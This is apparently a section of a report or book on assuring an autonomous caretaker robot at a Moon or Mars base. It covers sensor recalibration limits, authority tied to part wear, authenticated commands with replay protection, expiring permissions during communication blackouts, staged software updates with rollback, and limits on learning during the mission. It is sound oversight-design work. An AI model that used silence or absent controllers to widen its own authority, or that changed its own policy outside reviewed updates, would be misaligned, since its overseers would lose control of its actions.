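Sensors drift over the years. Before each job that involves contact, the robot could hold its empty hand still in two positions and compare the force readings with the hand's known weight. A 2-kilogram hand weighs about 3.2 newtons on the Moon, so a reading of 8 newtons would show that something was wrong.

Automatically correcting the wrist sensor's reading could hide a failing sensor. If the robot removed a 1-newton error every week, each correction would look small, but they would total 26 newtons after half a year. The robot should keep a running total of its corrections and stop contact work when the total reaches a fixed limit. Somebody can then check the sensor against the arm joints or the spring on the practice panel.

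The robot's authority should also depend on the age of its parts. Suppose a wrist joint lasted 400,000 movements on a test rig and makes 500 a day at the base. It would reach half its tested life after 400 days. Engineers might then restrict the robot to inspection and light cargo until it had fitted a spare wrist. The limit should apply even if the robot has a good record, because worn parts can work normally until shortly before they break.

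Extending a mission needs the same scrutiny as the original approval. If managers approved a robot for 300 days, they should not assume that the approval still holds on day 301, because the extension brings new risks and relies on older equipment.

### Commands and silence

The robot must verify that a command came from its controllers. They can attach a code calculated from the command and a secret key. The robot repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. This catches forged commands and nearly all garbled ones.

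An attacker could still record a genuine command to open a valve and send it again later. Each command therefore needs an expiry time and a serial number that the robot accepts only once. A code cannot protect against a mistaken or malicious person who has the key, so requests to increase the robot's authority should need two people with separate keys. ECSS lists a separate standard for the security of space systems.

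The robot should never treat silence from Earth as approval. Before a planned blackout, controllers would send it a list of the jobs it may do and when each permission ends. The robot would finish any repair in progress or make it safe, then switch to low-risk work. If an urgent fault met the written conditions for an emergency permission, the robot could act and would keep a full record.

If contact did not return on time, the robot should not gain authority just because people seemed absent. It could continue inspections, protect its battery and try other radio routes. Most of its permissions should expire, but a few protective ones, such as permission to close a valve on a leaking line, should remain as long as the base needs them.

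### Updating the software

Over several years, engineers will want to correct errors and add skills. They should introduce each update in stages:

1. Test the new version in simulation and on a matching robot on Earth, including replays of the caretaker's own recordings.
2. Send it to a separate part of the caretaker's memory, and check that it arrived complete and came from the right people.
3. Let the new version calculate commands while the old one still controls the robot, and compare the two.
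4. Switch over while the robot is parked, then repeat the practice tasks.
5. Restore authority one level at a time.

The robot should keep the old software version, along with the settings that match it, in memory that the new version cannot change. If the old program reads new calibration data, it may move the arm to the wrong place. A simple timer could restore the old version unless the new one passes its checks and controllers confirm the change in time. On Mars, the timer has to allow for the signal delay and the wait for the next relay pass.

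Going back to the old version does not fully restore the old level of safety, because the joints have worn since engineers tested that version and a tool may have changed. Controllers should therefore test the stored version from time to time, before they need it.

An update can also invalidate evidence about parts that it did not change. Robonaut 2's faster processors, for example, overloaded wiring that had worked for years. A new vision program might use so much computing time that an unchanged force limiter responds late. ECSS advises engineers to consider how a model update affects the software that guards the model. Engineers may also need to repeat tests after compressing a network to fit the flight computer, because compression can change the network's outputs.

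The assurance case helps engineers decide what to test again. If they update the program that guides the hand to the filter, the 300 trials no longer directly support the claim. The impact tests on the guard still support it, as long as the arm's maximum speed has not changed. The proof of the force limiter also holds if its code, sensor and timing have not changed. Topcu and colleagues think an assurance argument should ideally adapt continually as conditions change, in a way that everyone involved can follow.

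Delaying an update can be more dangerous than installing it before testing is complete, for instance when controllers discover that an attacker can forge commands. In that case, they could install the correction and reduce the robot's authority until they have repeated the tests. If the base cannot wait, the officials who accepted the original risk should compare the danger of updating with the danger of leaving the error in place.

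### Learning during the mission

A robot that changes its own policy is in effect updating its software without testing the update on Earth first. It might learn to pull harder on stuck filters because this usually works, and then break a brittle housing. It might also get worse at a rarely used skill while practising a common one, and nobody would notice until an emergency.

There is a good case for allowing some learning, because no simulation will match the base exactly and the robot will wear in ways its engineers did not predict. A fixed policy may become less safe as the robot changes. A caretaker with a damaged wheel or leg might need to learn new ways of moving, as the small robot Bert did when it gained an arm.

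Aviation is starting more cautiously. The Air Current reports that the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a planned aircraft standard, will cover only models that do not change after training and that learned from labelled examples. The ECSS handbook discusses systems that retrain themselves continuously, but mainly advises engineers to work out what safeguards such systems would need.

For hazardous tasks, the caretaker robot's policy should not change between approved updates. The robot can record its work and send the useful recordings to Earth, where engineers retrain the policy and test it before sending it back. This can take months, but a problem such as a sticking filter will probably still be there when the new version arrives.

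The robot could still adjust a few measured quantities by itself, such as the friction in a joint, within limits that engineers had tested. If it could not move otherwise, it could also practise with a damaged limb in an open area, away from pipes and hatches. Whatever it learned there should carry only the lowest authority until people on Earth had reviewed the recordings and tried the new movements on a robot with the same damage.
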